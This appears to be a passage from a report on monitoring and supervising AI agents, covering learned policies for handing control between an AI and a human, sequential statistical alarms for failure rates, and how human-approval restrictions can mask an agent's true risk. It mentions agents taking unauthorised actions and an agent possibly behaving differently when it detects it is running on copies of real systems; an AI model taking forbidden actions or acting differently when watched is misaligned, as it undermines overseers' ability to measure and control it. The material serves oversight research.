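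The policy was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The score in the table rewards progress and quality, and subtracts penalties for operation, checking, instability and handovers.

| Policy | Score if the AI starts in control | Score if a human starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with fading counts | −93.6 | −94.7 |
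| Learned policy without fading counts | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | n/a |
| Human always in control | n/a | −96.0 |

The policy with fading counts closes 93% of the gap between never switching and the full-information policy when the AI starts in control, and 75% when the human does. Without the fading counts, the learned policy does worse than leaving the human in control throughout. But two other learning algorithms did not improve with the same counts, and the published intervals don't include variation between training runs.

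The best amount of supervision depends heavily on how strongly one incident raises the chance of another. When the AI starts in control, the human is in control 0.9% of the time if this effect is half the simulator's normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength and 73.6% at one and a half times normal. The human's share also falls from 76.0% to 13.7% when the fixed cost of human control rises from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal value.

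An operator with a short log could not choose between these settings. Hawkes models with branching ratios of 0.4 and 0.8 fitted the agent service's three failures almost equally well. In the simulator, a twofold difference in excitation can mean the difference between almost no supervision and supervision nearly half the time.

The simulator also assumes that checking weakens the effect of past incidents and that the supervisor learns of every incident promptly. In AISI's July tests, however, the first alert came three days after the agents' behaviour began. Yan and colleagues leave such delays to future work and suggest that these delays could make continuous supervision more valuable.

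### Alarms that remain valid under constant checking

A system that updates its risk estimate after every task also tests it against the limit each time, and ordinary statistical tests are not designed for repeated testing. Suppose an operator tests each month's log separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Retesting the whole record as it grows raises the chance more slowly, because the tests share data. A standard two-sided 5% test still gives at least one false alarm about 19% of the time when repeated at ten equally spaced points, and about 25% of the time at twenty.

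An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running score that starts at 1 and does not tend to grow while the risk stays within its limit. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that such a score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check the score.

Suppose the agent company wants an alarm if its service fails more than once per million tasks. A simple score compares that rate with a worse one, such as four per million, and the alarm sounds if the score reaches 20. Each failure multiplies the score by 4, and each 100,000 tasks without a failure multiply it by exp(−0.3), or 0.74. The score is 0.4 just after the first failure, 1.3 after the second and 4.9 after the third. The alarm never sounds because seven months without failures had pushed the score too low for three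 failures to raise it to 20.

The company could have prepared for a sudden deterioration by planning ten scores at launch, one starting each month, and using their average. The average is still a valid e-process, and it reaches 15 after the third failure. That would have set off an alarm with a threshold of 10, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 10%. The company could not look at the log first and then use only the score that started in month 8, which reaches 40, because choosing the start date afterwards removes that limit.

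These scores require only that the chance of failure on the next task, given everything that has happened so far, is within the limit, so failures don't have to be independent.

Human reviewers can rarely check every task. Banerjee and Raju describe prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines a small set of true labels with many labels from a model. The general idea is to use the true labels to correct the model's errors. For example, if an automatic grader marks 2.0% of all tasks as failures, and a random sample shows that it undercounts by 0.5 percentage points, the corrected estimate is 2.5%. The monitor calculates a lower bound on the risk that remains valid over time and can raise an alarm when that bound is above the limit.

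An alarm of this kind sounds only when there is evidence of danger, whereas a limit on the upper bound keeps a system restricted until there is evidence of safety. With a limit of one failure per million tasks, the agent service would never have qualified to run unrestricted, because its upper bound was always at least 1.7 per million, but the simple alarm would never have sounded. An operator with little data has to decide which kind of evidence to require before acting.

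### When a restriction hides the risk

A restriction changes the data that the next estimate depends on. Suppose the agent company starts requiring human approval at the end of month 10, and reviewers stop four out of five unauthorised actions. The service would then fail once per million tasks instead of five times. Its chance of completing the 580,000 clean tasks needed to lower its upper bound to three per million would rise from about 5% to 56%. After such a run, the company would remove the approval step, although the agent itself would be as risky as before.

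The estimate can also get stuck at a high level. If Darwinian Memory blocks a plan, the agent stops replaying it, so the plan gains no successes that could lower its score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in LiSA, where the evidence about a general rule depends partly on whether the threshold let the guardrail use that rule. Rebuilding the rules from all past reports reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

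Yan and colleagues' policy also returns control to the AI after a period of human supervision without incidents. This is reasonable in their simulator, because the effect of past incidents fades there. In a real project, there might be no incidents only because the human was catching the AI's mistakes.

The simplest remedy is to keep a separate record for each level of restriction, so that tasks completed without failure under human approval count only as evidence about the service when it requires approval. This prevents the false recovery, but the company then gets no new evidence about the unrestricted service and has no statistical basis for lifting the restrictions.

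The company could also count the actions that reviewers refuse. In the example, 580,000 tasks would produce about 2.3 refused actions and 0.6 failures, which together give the original rate. Reviewing takes time, and the count is accurate only if reviewers pay attention. The count also can't show what the agent would have done next if a reviewer had approved the action.

CENTRY includes past restrictions in its model's inputs, so it could in principle learn their effects. It also stores its explanations of unusual behaviour as provisional records until other evidence supports them, so that it doesn't train on unsupported explanations. Gathering that evidence takes audits or controlled experiments. A monitor that only has data on a system under restriction would still have to extrapolate to how the system behaves unrestricted.

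Leaving a random sample of tasks unrestricted gives direct evidence, but any failures among them do real harm. It is also slow when failures are rare. If the company exempted 1% of its tasks from approval and the failure rate was five per million tasks, it would expect one failure every 200 months. Running the agent on copies of customers' systems would avoid the harm, but the copies cost money and the agent may behave differently if it can tell that they are copies.

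Gradually restoring an AI's freedom limits the harm from a mistaken decision and produces evidence about the unrestricted service, but it is slow. If the company removed the approval step for a fifth of its tasks, it would need 29 months to complete 580,000 of them without a failure, and it would probably have replaced the model several times by then.
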